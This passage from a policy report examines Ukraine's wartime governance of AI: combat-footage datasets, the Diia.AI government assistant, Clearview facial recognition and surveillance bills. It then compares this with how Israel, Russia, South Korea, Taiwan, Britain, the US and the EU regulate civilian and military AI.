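The ministry says it anonymises the data to protect personnel who are still fighting. Combat footage also shows Russian soldiers, prisoners and civilians, and it is unclear what the ministry does to protect them. In footage taken from high up, a person is often only a few dozen pixels. But the last seconds of an attack drone's video can show a face clearly, and facial recognition could then identify the person. Ukrainian agencies already have this technology through the American company Clearview AI. Even without a face, the date and place could be enough for a family to recognise someone's death.

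The Third Geneva Convention requires states to protect prisoners of war from "public curiosity". Training a model in a closed system is probably compatible with that rule, because it does not put prisoners on public display. A leaked video of a man surrendering could do so and also expose his relatives to punishment in Russia. Blurring faces would remove much of this risk and barely affect models trained to detect tanks or drones.

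Removing people from the data altogether could be worse for civilians. A model learns to tell soldiers from civilians only if it has seen labelled examples of both. The ministry's announced categories for Avengers Labs are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers are not among them, though the full dataset may have more categories. If "infantry" is the only label for people, the model will tend to label a farmer as infantry. The ministry could add labels for people and vehicles that must not be attacked, and require every partner to report how often its model mistakes them for targets.

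### New uses and unpublished terms

The first British product from the partnership is a system for guarding sites away from the front. It uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect nearby activity. Britain will install it first at a military site, to guard against protesters and spies, according to the government's announcement. The government has also suggested using it at airports, prisons, railways and power plants.

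Within six months of the March resolution, data from a war had gone into a tool for watching people, including protesters. Guarding a military base is still a legitimate purpose, and a buried cable reveals less about a passer-by than a camera does. Resolution No. 310 describes the project's purpose as developing military AI, which may cover guarding a base, but a prison or a railway station would be hard to describe as military. Whether Britain needs Ukraine's permission for such uses depends on the agreement between them. In Denmark, EU law would limit some of them, because the AI Act applies to a military model once somebody uses it for policing.

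Outsiders can check little of this. In March, Macaulay found it unclear how Ukraine would charge for access, which the resolution leaves to each agreement. The defence ministry both promotes and polices the platform. The resolution lets it admit a foreign government under an access agreement instead of a treaty, so parliament probably does not always have to approve the deal.

Secrecy is justified for the footage, the security measures and the details of what each model can do. It is harder to justify for the partners' names, since governments have already announced several of them. The ministry could publish who has access, for what purposes and whether they pay, and report each year how many applications it refused and how many breaches it found. Parliament's defence committee could see the agreements in private and check whether Ukraine has kept any rights in the models. Those rights would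 be much easier to negotiate before a partner takes the model weights abroad.

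## AI in public services and surveillance under martial law

Many Ukrainians now encounter AI when they need a document from the state or pass through a checkpoint. Government offices have lost staff to the army and to emigration, the state spends most of its own revenue on defence, and Russian attacks on the power grid interrupt office work. Millions of people who have moved within the country or abroad need new documents but often can't visit the office that keeps their records. A chatbot can answer their questions outside office hours and wherever they live, and each extra question costs the state very little.

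Copying an address from a register onto a certificate takes up a clerk's time but requires no judgement, so there is good reason to automate it. The case is weaker for a decision such as whether a shelled flat is fit to live in, because somebody has to weigh the evidence and answer for the result. Digital services also need electricity and working servers. In March 2022 Ukraine's Cabinet allowed state bodies to keep their data in foreign data centres during martial law, out of reach of Russian missiles. This made the services harder to destroy but increased their dependence on foreign companies.

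### What Diia's assistant can do

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation put a public test version of an assistant called Diia.AI on the Diia web portal in September 2025, according to Frolova's *Ukraine Launches World’s First AI Assistant for Government Services via Diia*. It answered questions and could issue an income certificate in the chat. In May 2026 the ministry added the assistant to the mobile app with three more services, according to its *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The assistant now issues residence certificates for adults and for children, and it tells drivers about new traffic fines and sends them a payment link.

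Suppose a woman who has moved from Kharkiv to Lviv asks Diia.AI for proof of her address. In a typical system, a language model works out which service she wants, and ordinary software then fetches her record and fills in the certificate. If Diia.AI works this way, the model can choose the wrong service but can't invent an address. No official seems to approve each certificate, though a driver who uses the service for a fine still decides whether to pay it.

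The assistant can therefore do little unsupervised, and mostly gives people information that the state already holds about them. The ministry wants it to do more, as part of an "agentic state" in which software would offer services before people ask. A parent who writes "I've had a baby" would get help with the paperwork and an offer to apply for a package of baby supplies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). In *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app*, the technical director of the ministry's AI centre explained that it chose to begin with the ten most requested services because just 20 services account for 70% of requests in Diia.

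RBC-Ukraine reported that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the portal version and ordered just over 6,000 certificates. That is about one certificate for every 33 users, so most people probably came for advice or out of curiosity. Diia.AI reached far more people in the app, where it had a million users a week after launch, according to RazomUA's *Million in a Week* (2026).

### When the assistant is wrong

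In May 2026 the ministry described the app version as an open test that was "still learning" and asked the public to try different requests, but its announcement did not explain who corrects mistakes or where to complain. *Ukraine Shouldn't Be AI Testing Ground, Order of Malta Warns* (Makarevych, 2026) reported that experts at a humanitarian conference in Kyiv that summer argued that Ukraine must not become a playground for unethical AI experiments. Issuing residence certificates is a mild experiment, but a million people took part within a week.

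An error on a certificate, such as an old address, is fairly easy to fix because the holder can see it and ask the office that keeps the register to correct it. Bad advice from an AI assistant can do more harm. If the assistant wrongly tells a displaced pensioner that he does not qualify for an allowance, he may never apply. No official has refused him, so he has no decision to appeal, and he may not know that anything went wrong.

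Even under martial law, Article 64 of Ukraine's constitution forbids the state to limit people's rights to petition public bodies, challenge their decisions in court and claim compensation for unlawful ones. The 2010 data protection law also entitles people to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a wrong answer in a chat. The ministry could give each conversation a reference number, link advice to the official rule, and add a button that passes the conversation to a person.

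The Ukrainian government already has a chatbot that passes difficult questions to staff, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the government's use of AI. The chatbot, Natalka, serves organisations that want to connect to Diia. It handled 2,300 requests in five months, or about 15 a day, and reportedly cut the specialists' workload by 30%. Diia.AI would need many more staff to offer the same service, and a shortage of staff is one of the reasons the government has Diia.AI.

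### Syaivo and foreign technology

Diia.AI runs on Gemini, Google's language model, through Google's cloud platform Vertex AI. The digital ministry promises that personal data remains within Diia's secured perimeter and doesn't enter the "public" Gemini model. This is harder to arrange for what people type than for register data, which Diia can add after the model has identified the service. A widow who asks about payments after her husband's death at the front has put personal information in the question itself. Diia has to either remove such details before the text reaches the model or include part of Google's cloud in its "perimeter".

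Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, wants more independence. In Shevchenko's interview, he argued that keeping personal and other data in Ukraine matters more than matching the quality of the largest American models. Those models are closed and too big for Ukrainian businesses to run themselves. He thinks smaller open models, which anyone can download, are good enough for most tasks if developers connect them to reliable Ukrainian sources.

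As part of this plan, the ministry is developing Syaivo, the national language model, with the mobile operator Kyivstar for use in Diia, legal work and education. The OECD gave Syaivo's target release date as December 2025, but the June 2026 operational plan set December 2026 as the deadline for an open Ukrainian language model. Kyslyi expects more Ukrainian training data to make a model's language more natural and reduce the influence of Russian propaganda, which gets into training data because the internet has more Russian text than Ukrainian.

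Syaivo reportedly builds on Gemma, an open Google model, so it would not be entirely Ukrainian either. But Ukraine would depend on Google less than it does with Gemini, because it could keep running a model it had downloaded, whereas Google can withdraw Gemini or change its price. Ukraine would still need foreign chips, and Nvidia is a partner in the planned AI Factory. In *A year of AI-driven transformation*, the ministry wrote that it was laying the foundation for "sovereign AI" with Google, Meta, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and Deloitte. Sovereignty in this sense means that Ukraine controls its data and can keep services running, even if the technology is foreign.

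War also makes it less obvious that data are safer inside the country. A server in Kyiv is beyond the control of an American company but within range of Russian missiles and subject to power cuts. In December 2024 a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia disabled the justice ministry's registers for weeks. It is probably safest to keep working copies of important systems both in Ukraine and abroad, though this costs more than keeping them in one place.

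### Slow businesses and missing oversight

Ukrainian businesses have been slower than the state to adopt AI. In 2025, 4.6% of enterprises used it, compared with about 20% in the EU, and that share would have to grow sixteenfold to meet Ukraine's target of 75% by 2030. The ministry could reach a million people by adding one feature to Diia, an app they already had, whereas thousands of businesses must each decide to buy software, train staff and reorganise work, often during power cuts and with employees away in the army. Diia's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how soon businesses will use AI, and the ministry's hope of making Ukraine one of the world's top three countries for AI integration depends on adoption in both public services and business.

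The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, credited Ukraine's government for its digital infrastructure but found large gaps in oversight. Its review covers developments up to June 2025, before Diia.AI was available. Ukraine had no dedicated AI supervisor and no central register of government AI systems. Tenders contained no clauses on AI ethics or risk, and the guidelines for public servants were voluntary. The government had no standard system for measuring error rates or savings, and officials sometimes launched pilot projects before anyone had published an assessment of their effects.

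| When | What the OECD recommends |
|---|---|
| Immediately, during the war | Put ethical principles into practice, train public servants, write guidelines for whole organisations, test services with users, monitor performance |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Create a permanent coordinating body, develop rules for buying AI, set up an independent regulator |
| Long term | Improve shared data systems, make the ministry's AI centre a hub for collaboration, set criteria for starting and ending pilots |

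Much of this order is sensible, because the government can test a chatbot with users next month, while a regulator needs money and specialists. But the ministry should set its criteria for ending pilots much earlier, because it is already testing Diia.AI on the public. With a few days of work, it could decide now how many wrong answers would lead it to suspend a service. The OECD also expected the law on the digital regulator by the end of 2026, but the ministry's June plan schedules the bill for 2028.

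### Facial recognition with Clearview AI

Unlike Diia.AI, which people choose to use, the American facial recognition company Clearview AI includes people in its database without giving them a choice. It collected billions of pictures from websites and social media, including more than two billion from Russian sites such as VKontakte. Its software converts each face into a set of numbers. When an official uploads a photograph, the software finds the most similar sets and returns the matching pictures with links to their source pages. Officials can identify someone by fingerprints only if the state already has that person's prints, but this method can identify an enemy soldier from a photo he once posted online.

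Clearview offered Ukraine free access to its facial recognition software days after the invasion. IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022) reports that by early April 2022, five agencies had more than 200 accounts and had made over 5,000 searches. Bergengruen's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* reports that by November 2023, more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the software and had made at least 350,000 searches. The users included the police, the border guards, the State Bureau of Investigation and the prosecutor's office for Crimea. The 2023 figures are three years old, so use may have changed considerably since then.

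Ukrainian officials first used Clearview's facial recognition software to identify Russian soldiers, living and dead. The interior ministry published the names of the dead on a website that their families could search, partly to counter Russian denials of heavy losses. Other officials used Clearview to look for infiltrators at checkpoints and to help people who had lost their papers. Crimean prosecutors used it to identify more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia and to trace 198 children whom Russia had taken from Ukraine. The State Bureau of Investigation also used it to find drug dealers unconnected with the war.

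Ukrainian officials told Bergengruen that Clearview had helped identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, which would be about two for every three of the 350,000 searches. Such a high rate is surprising because the searches also covered children, collaborators, ordinary suspects and people without papers, and some were presumably repeats. The agencies may have counted likely matches that nobody confirmed.

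### Errors and how officials handle them

Clearview advertises an accuracy of 99.85%. Such figures usually come from tests on good photographs of people who are in the database. They do not measure how well the software performs on a burned face, or how often it suggests a stranger when the right person is missing from the database. At a checkpoint, even software with a very low error rate can flag more innocent people than infiltrators. If guards screened 100,000 travellers, ten of them infiltrators, and the software wrongly flagged 0.15% of the innocent ones, it would flag about 150 innocent people and at most ten infiltrators.

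There is little public evidence about facial recognition errors in Ukraine. OECD's *Clearview AI's Facial Recognition Use in Ukraine Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2023), a machine-written entry in its incident database, mentions psychological harm from misidentifications but gives no number. The Ukrainian Week's *Ukraine’s Bill 11031* (2024) describes a case in the United States in which police detained Randall Reed over thefts in a state he had never visited, after a false match that reportedly came from Clearview. In Ukraine, a false match could also lead a family to believe that a living son is dead, or cause a displaced man to be suspected of collaboration.

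Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, described the tool's safeguards to The Record. An administrator in each agency can see who searches and why, users must enter a case number and a type of crime before searching, and the company can cut off anyone who abuses the tool. These controls are useful, but they depend on the agencies themselves and on a company that wants the agencies' approval. The interviewer also said that the IT Army, a group of volunteer hackers, had demonstrated a program resembling Clearview's. If it was Clearview's, access had spread beyond trained investigators.

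In the headline of *CEO of the American company Clearview AI* (2023), the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine says the company's software "identified invaders and traitors". Outside checks matter because software can only suggest that two faces match, and a court has to decide whether someone committed treason.

### The legal basis

Officials rely mainly on general powers to investigate crime and protect national security. The 2010 data protection law restricts the use of biometric data, such as face measurements, but exempts state bodies that investigate crimes, conduct counter-intelligence or fight terrorism within their legal powers. The law was not written for searches through billions of faces and sets no specific conditions for them, such as requiring a judge's permission or limiting them to serious crimes.

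Martial law widens these powers. The president's decree allows limits on the constitutional right to private life, and Ukraine has derogated from parts of the European Convention on Human Rights, which suspends some of its duties under the treaty during the emergency. The derogation covers private life (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 10) and freedom of assembly (Article 11), among other rights. Ukraine narrowed the list in 2024 and appears to have removed the ban on discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, which would mean that both apply in full again. These two rights are important for facial recognition because some systems make more mistakes with certain groups, and people need a way to contest a false match.

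The convention allows a derogation only for measures that the emergency strictly requires. Searching for infiltrators near the front could well meet that test, but finding a drug dealer in Lviv probably could not, so the police would have to justify that search under the ordinary rules. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester after the Moscow police used facial recognition to find him. The court called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and Ukraine's general provisions might not meet those requirements in an ordinary case.

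Clearview also complicates accession to the EU. Regulators in several EU countries have found its data collection illegal, and the Swedish data protection authority fined the police in 2021 for using it. In Britain, Clearview is still fighting a fine and an order to delete data, and it argues that deletion could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Ukrainian investigators could therefore lose the tool through a foreign court case, whatever their own parliament decides.

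Bill No. 8153 would bring Ukraine's data protection law closer to the EU's. Parliament was preparing it for a second reading in June 2026, according to Ukrainianwall.com's *Зйомку на вулиці можуть заборонити* (2026), and it is unclear whether the bill has passed since. The lawyer Tetiana Kozachenko warned in that article that the bill could restrict filming in public places and so hinder journalists and public scrutiny. EU law requires exemptions for journalism, which Ukraine could copy.

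Another bill, No. 10242, would punish people who spread restricted data from state registers during martial law with two to five years in prison. In October 2026 the speaker of parliament ordered urgent preparation of the bill, according to Закон і Бізнес's *За поширення даних з реєстрів хочуть давати до 5 років* (2026). Tougher penalties have a purpose, because leaked registers can help Russia find soldiers' families. But media groups object that the bill exempts only whistleblowers who follow the anti-corruption law, and that investigators could use it to identify journalists' sources. The bill could also deter people from revealing that officials had misused a surveillance database.

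### A single network of cameras

Unlike Clearview, which starts with a photograph that an official already has, street cameras can collect new images all day. Kyiv installed cameras with facial recognition before the full-scale invasion. In the underground, a camera takes 10 to 30 pictures a second, selects the best five and sends them to a server, which stores the data for a month, according to CEDEM's *Cameras with facial recognition on city streets. Is it legal?* A city company runs the system, and the interior ministry and the Security Service of Ukraine develop its algorithms.

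In February 2024 seven members of Ukraine's ruling party proposed connecting video surveillance systems nationwide. Their bill, No. 11031, would cover public places, vehicles and important facilities, according to Centre UA's *Draft bill # 11031 of February 20, 2024*. The network could use the national biometric system to recognise faces and draw on registers of citizens, vehicles and taxpayers, according to Biometric Update's *Ukraine prepares law to unify its biometric surveillance systems*. An officer who now has to ask a city for a recording could then follow a named person from camera to camera. Parliament put the bill on its agenda, but it is unclear whether it has gone further.

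Supporters say that shared technical standards and a single system would improve public and state security. In a country where Russia recruits saboteurs, searching recordings quickly could help catch them. Critics object to the bill's reach and doubt its usefulness. The Ukrainian Institute of Mass Information fears the "uncontrolled use of artificial intelligence" on video from public places, and a lawyer interviewed in UNN's *Lawyer on the draft law on video monitoring* warned of data leaks and abuse by the interior ministry. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Security with Several “Buts”* concludes that the current text would not improve security and would create new obstacles to it.

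Cameras can also help the enemy. In October 2026 Ukraine's Security Service found about 40,000 cameras that Russia could use to spy or to adjust its strikes, according to ZMINA's *Ukrainian security service discovers about 40,000 video cameras Russians could use* (2026). Intruders often get in through weak device security. A central network could enforce better passwords and updates, but an intruder who broke into it might see footage from many streets. The same measures, such as storing less video and keeping systems separate, therefore often protect both privacy and security.

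### What the two sides disagree about

The security case for facial recognition is strongest when an official has a specific face to identify and no other quick way to do it. Few people would object to using it to find an abducted child or identify a dead soldier. Leonid Tymchenko, then a deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that Russian soldiers began wearing masks even in summer because they knew Ukraine could identify them. Masks probably make facial recognition less useful against soldiers who are still fighting.

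Rights lawyers mostly worry about what the practice could lead to. Tetiana Avdieieva of Digital Security Lab Ukraine told Bergengruen that the authorities could later use such tools to persecute activists, and that Russia could gain access to them. She also objected that Ukraine was justifying a worldwide breach of personal data on the grounds that it was useful in war. The expansion she feared had already begun by 2023. The State Bureau of Investigation called Clearview "an integral part of our work", and Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, suggested also using it in customs and banking, neither of which requires identifying enemy soldiers.

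Both sides could accept much of the current use if Ukraine separated it by purpose. At the moment, the same account can apparently be used to identify bodies and to search for Ukrainian protesters. Identifying bodies requires access to Russian social media pictures, but it doesn't require the ability to search for protesters.

Public trust in these systems is hard to judge. In the Kantar survey on an AI law, supporters far outnumbered opponents, but many people were undecided. This suggests a demand for rules more than distrust of the state, and the undecided may have known little about the subject. Diia.AI's million users are weak evidence of trust, because people use a state app when they need a state document. Someone can trust the app with an address and still object to police face searches, so a useful survey would measure attitudes to each separately, before and after respondents are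 told the error rates.

### Safeguards during the war and after it

The government can introduce several safeguards without waiting for peace, because they take little time or add only a short step to a search.

| Safeguard | Feasible during the war | Easier in peace |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose | A list of permitted uses for each agency | A full public debate on whether to keep the tool |
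| Checks on matches | A second officer and separate evidence before an arrest or a notice of death | Independent accuracy tests on Ukrainian cases |
| Outside oversight | Confidential inspection of a sample of searches | A regulator with technical staff and power to fine |
| Notice to people | An explanation and a way to complain after a wrongful detention | Notice to most people whom officials searched for |
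| Data storage | Automatic deletion of pictures of cleared travellers | Review of the remaining wartime records |

The second officer is probably the most valuable of these. At a busy checkpoint, guards can't spend an hour investigating every match, but they can question the traveller and compare documents before detaining anyone. Officials usually have time to look for a tattoo, a document or another photograph before they publish a dead soldier's name.

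The parliamentary Ombudsman's office, which already handles data protection complaints, could inspect the searches. If its staff checked 200 at random each month and found 30 without a valid case number, they could report the problem to parliament in private, without revealing anyone's identity to Russia. This would require security clearance for the inspectors and access to the logs, but no new regulator. Telling people that officials have searched for them is much harder in wartime, because a notice could warn a spy. A law could delay the notice until the investigation ends and require a judge to approve any longer delay.

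## Other states at war, under threat and at peace

Ukrainian officials cite the war as a reason for keeping civilian AI rules voluntary for now, leaving defence out of the planned AI law and approving weapons quickly. If they are right, states at war should make these choices more often than states at peace, and each state should have started making them after its fighting began. Timing is usually the better test, because a country that goes to war still has most of the institutions, industries and allies it had the year before, whereas two countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference is the cause.

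This section compares the states on four points: whether each has a binding AI law for civilian uses, whether that law excludes defence, who approves military AI, and whether the rules changed after fighting began.

### Israel

Israel's innovation minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the country's policy on civilian AI on 13 December 2023, about two months after the Hamas attack of 7 October and the start of the war in Gaza, according to IAPP's *Proactive caution*. But the ministry had published a first draft on 17 November 2022. law.co.il's *Israel Innovation Authority Publishes Draft Policy for Regulation and Ethics* reported that this draft already advised against horizontal legislation, meaning a single law for AI in every sector. The final version kept the draft's principles and added to them, according to AYR's *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023),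 a law firm's note to clients. The war therefore can't explain the main choice, to advise against a single AI law, although Israel wasn't fully at peace in 2022 either, having fought in Gaza that August.

In *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology recommends that each sector's regulator decide whether AI in its field needs new rules. Regulators should consider voluntary standards, self-regulation and sandboxes, and a coordination centre would keep their decisions consistent. Officials would reconsider from time to time whether Israel needs a general law. The policy's ethical principles are not binding, and the ministry doesn't want them used even to interpret existing law. The policy covers only the private sector, so it needed no exclusion for the army.

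Ukraine's voluntary stage looks much the same. The main difference is that Ukraine has promised to follow it with a binding law because it is seeking to join the EU.

The war seems to have changed Israel's military practice much more than its civilian policy. In November 2023 and April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call described two targeting systems, citing Israeli intelligence officers. The Gospel suggested buildings to bomb. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point it had marked about 37,000 as suspected members. The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.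 One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently check each target against international law and the army's own directives. In both accounts, a person approves each target, but they differ over how much checking that person did. Outsiders can't settle the question without the approval records, which the army has not published.

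The evidence that approval moved down the ranks is firmer. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes on many more kinds of target and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack but maintained that it had followed the law. The order applied to all strikes, not just those on targets suggested by software, but it increased the number of software suggestions that could lead to a strike. Israel had already used AI targeting in the Gaza fighting of May 2021, which suggests that the war changed what officers were allowed to do with the software more than the software itself.

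### Russia

Russia, which started the war in Ukraine, has also had to govern AI while fighting. Its main tool for civilian AI is the experimental legal regime. This works like a regulatory sandbox but has more legal force, because the government can exempt participants from specific legal requirements for a fixed time, for example to let a company run driverless lorries on a public road. Ukraine's experimental projects can't override a statute in this way.

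Russia passed a law for AI experiments in Moscow in April 2020 and a national law on experimental regimes that July, well before the full-scale invasion. The war did not stop it from adding civilian safeguards. In July 2024 it made the national regimes slightly stricter. Participants must now insure themselves against harm they cause to others, and a commission investigates cases in which AI has caused harm. Russia still had no general AI law at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether one has passed since.

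On the military side, Russia has tightened central control. The defence ministry had a department for AI by August 2022, six months into the invasion. In May 2025 the government was setting up a state-controlled Centre for AI Development to coordinate ministries, regions and businesses, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute expected the Kremlin to use the centre for military AI too. Volunteers had pioneered much of Russia's drone and AI work, but the state was now keeping some volunteer groups away from the front and restricting their fundraising. The state also reportedly put 243 billion roubles (about $3 billion) into 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024.

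Russia and Ukraine face the same jammers in the same war, but they moved the authority to choose weapons in nearly opposite directions. Russia centralised it, and Ukraine gave hundreds of units their own budgets for drones. The Institute for the Study of War thinks bureaucracy may deprive Russian developers of some of the independence they need for breakthroughs, while Euromaidan Press points out that centralised production helps Russia scale up a technology once it works.

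It is harder to say who approves a Russian AI weapon. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia has published less and less about military AI since 2022, although several bodies connected to the defence ministry are working on it. They include the ERA Institute, subsidiaries of the state arms group Rostec, and Southern Federal University, but knowing who the developers are does not tell us who can reject their work.

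### South Korea

South Korea has lived under an armistice with nuclear-armed North Korea since 1953, without a peace treaty, but it still adopted a general AI law. The National Assembly merged 20 bills into the law and passed it on 26 December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

The law defines "high-impact" AI by a list of uses. The list, as translated by the American research centre CSET in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, loan decisions, exam marking and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. None of the listed uses is military. Companies that offer high-impact AI must manage the risks, explain results as far as the technology allows, keep records and provide human oversight.

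Article 4(2) of South Korea's AI law exempts AI developed and used exclusively for national defence or security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The wording resembles the EU's, but in South Korea a presidential decree designates the exempt systems. If the government designates narrow categories, the boundary could be clearer than in the EU, where the exemption depends on each system's purpose.

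The civilian rules are binding but mild. The law bans no uses of AI, and the largest fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), less than a thousandth of the largest fixed fine under the EU AI Act. The science ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, a critical article published by IAPP, argued that the draft enforcement decree prioritized industrial promotion so heavily that regulation became largely symbolic. Its main example was the renaming of the National AI Committee as the National AI Strategy Committee. A name is weak evidence, but the small fines and the grace period also support the argument. An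 amendment that took effect in July 2026 has public bodies consider AI products first when they buy, as Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported.

South Korea differs from Ukraine most in its plans for military AI, which its general AI law leaves out. On 27 January 2026, five days after the general law took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate law on defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). On 6 November the strategy committee made closing the legal gap in defence and security one of its four principles for AI legislation, as 김 reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). In most other fields, the committee wants ministries to amend existing laws before proposing new ones. The January bill's progress is unclear, and a defence AI law could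 promote the technology more than it limits it.

The government has also been changing who oversees military purchases. A draft decree from early 2026 would replace the director of force policy on the committee that approves major weapons purchases with a new assistant defence minister, whose post supports AI and other advanced technology. The committee would then include someone whose job covers AI, but that person would also be responsible for promoting it.

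Defence is a smaller part of South Korea's AI policy than of Ukraine's. The national action plan for 2026–2028 lists it tenth of 12 strategic areas, after computing infrastructure, talent, regulatory reform and culture. The order may not be a ranking, but unlike Ukraine's three-stage strategy, the plan does not make the army the starting point for everyone else. Still, on 12 October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI centres, where researchers will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect dangerous chemicals, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026).

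### Taiwan

The government in Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan promulgated its AI law on 14 January 2026, and the law took effect the same day.

Unlike the EU and South Korea, Taiwan did not exclude defence from its AI law. Article 19 of Taiwan's AI Basic Act requires the government to assess risks whenever it uses AI to do its work or provide services, and to adopt rules or internal controls suited to that work. Read literally, this includes the armed forces. Under Article 5, the government must avoid uses of AI that harm people's lives and freedom, but also those that harm national security, so the defence ministry could cite it to defend an AI weapon.

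The missing exclusion matters less than it would in the EU, because the act mainly sets out principles and instructions to the government and contains no penalties. Li and Hsiung conclude in *AI Watch* that it places no obligations on the private sector. Tseng and Cheng write in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force* that high-risk products must carry clear warnings. The two readings are compatible for now, because the warnings apply only to products the authorities have classified as high-risk, and the detailed rules were still to come. The digital ministry has since issued a first version of its risk classification framework, according to Morrison Foerster. Ministries have until January 2028 to bring their laws and measures into line with the act.

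Taiwan's legislators wrote a preference for adoption into the country's AI act. Under Article 11, if the rules on AI development conflict with other regulations, officials should favour the interpretation that helps new technologies and services, as long as it respects the act's seven principles, which include privacy and accountability. Ukraine expressed a similar preference, but only in a draft strategy. In May 2026 Taiwan's Cabinet announced a national AI strategy committee and a first development plan, and promised to protect social welfare and human rights, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026).

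The act creates no special procedure for approving military AI. The defence ministry would presumably carry out the risk assessments for its own systems, but it is unclear whether it has done any.

### States at peace

Britain turned towards faster adoption of AI in 2025 without being at war. In January the government accepted a plan with 50 recommendations for building computing capacity and spreading AI through the economy and public services. A month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour party had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

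American policy changed more sharply. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan that aimed to remove rules slowing AI down. The United States had no general federal law on civilian AI, although some states had passed their own.

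Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the US Congress has made most of its AI law through the annual defence bill, as Kraus found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). Federal legislation covers military AI more thoroughly than civilian AI, which is almost the reverse of the European arrangement. Members of Congress use the defence bill mostly because it passes every year, so they can attach measures to it that might fail alone.

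The bill that became law in December 2025 has nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to write standards, and one creates a committee of senior officials to work out policy on advanced AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The law also lets the Pentagon set up an AI institute for research and training (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Congress passed the bill before the American war with Iran in 2026, so the war did not cause it. It is unclear whether the war has changed any American rule on military AI.

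The United States and Britain had written rules for approving military AI in peacetime. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI that makes named senior officers responsible for how AI is used. Suppliers can also impose limits. The American company Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon after refusing to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Euromaidan Press.

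The EU has a much stricter civilian law but has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by at least a year, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Ukraine also postponed its own AI standards by a year, so missing standards can delay regulation with or without a war.

Other peaceful countries have made similar choices. The stated purpose of Japan's AI act of June 2025 is to promote research and use. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, and Article 1 of Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) excludes AI that serves only defence, security or government cryptography.

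### The four answers compared

| State | Binding civilian AI law? | Defence excluded? | Who approves military AI? | Change after fighting began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At war** | | | | |
| Ukraine | Not yet | Planned | Defence ministry and General Staff | Faster approval, units buy for themselves |
| Israel | No general law | Policy covers only private firms | Army, detailed procedure secret | Civilian approach unchanged, strike approval loosened |
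| Russia | No general law by end of 2025 | Trial regimes mainly civilian | Unclear | More central control, stricter civilian trials |
| **Under threat** | | | | |
| South Korea | Yes, fines mostly deferred | Yes, separate law planned | Defence ministry and acquisition committee | No current war |
| Taiwan | Yes, mainly principles for government | No | Defence ministry, no special procedure in the act | No current war |
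| **At peace in 2025** | | | | |
| Britain | No general law by end of 2025 | No law to exclude it from | Defence ministry, under its 2024 directive | No current war |
| United States | No general federal law | No, defence has its own AI provisions | Senior Pentagon officials for some autonomous weapons | Main rules predate the Iran war |
| EU | Yes, high-risk duties postponed | Yes | Member states | No current war |

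### How much the war explains

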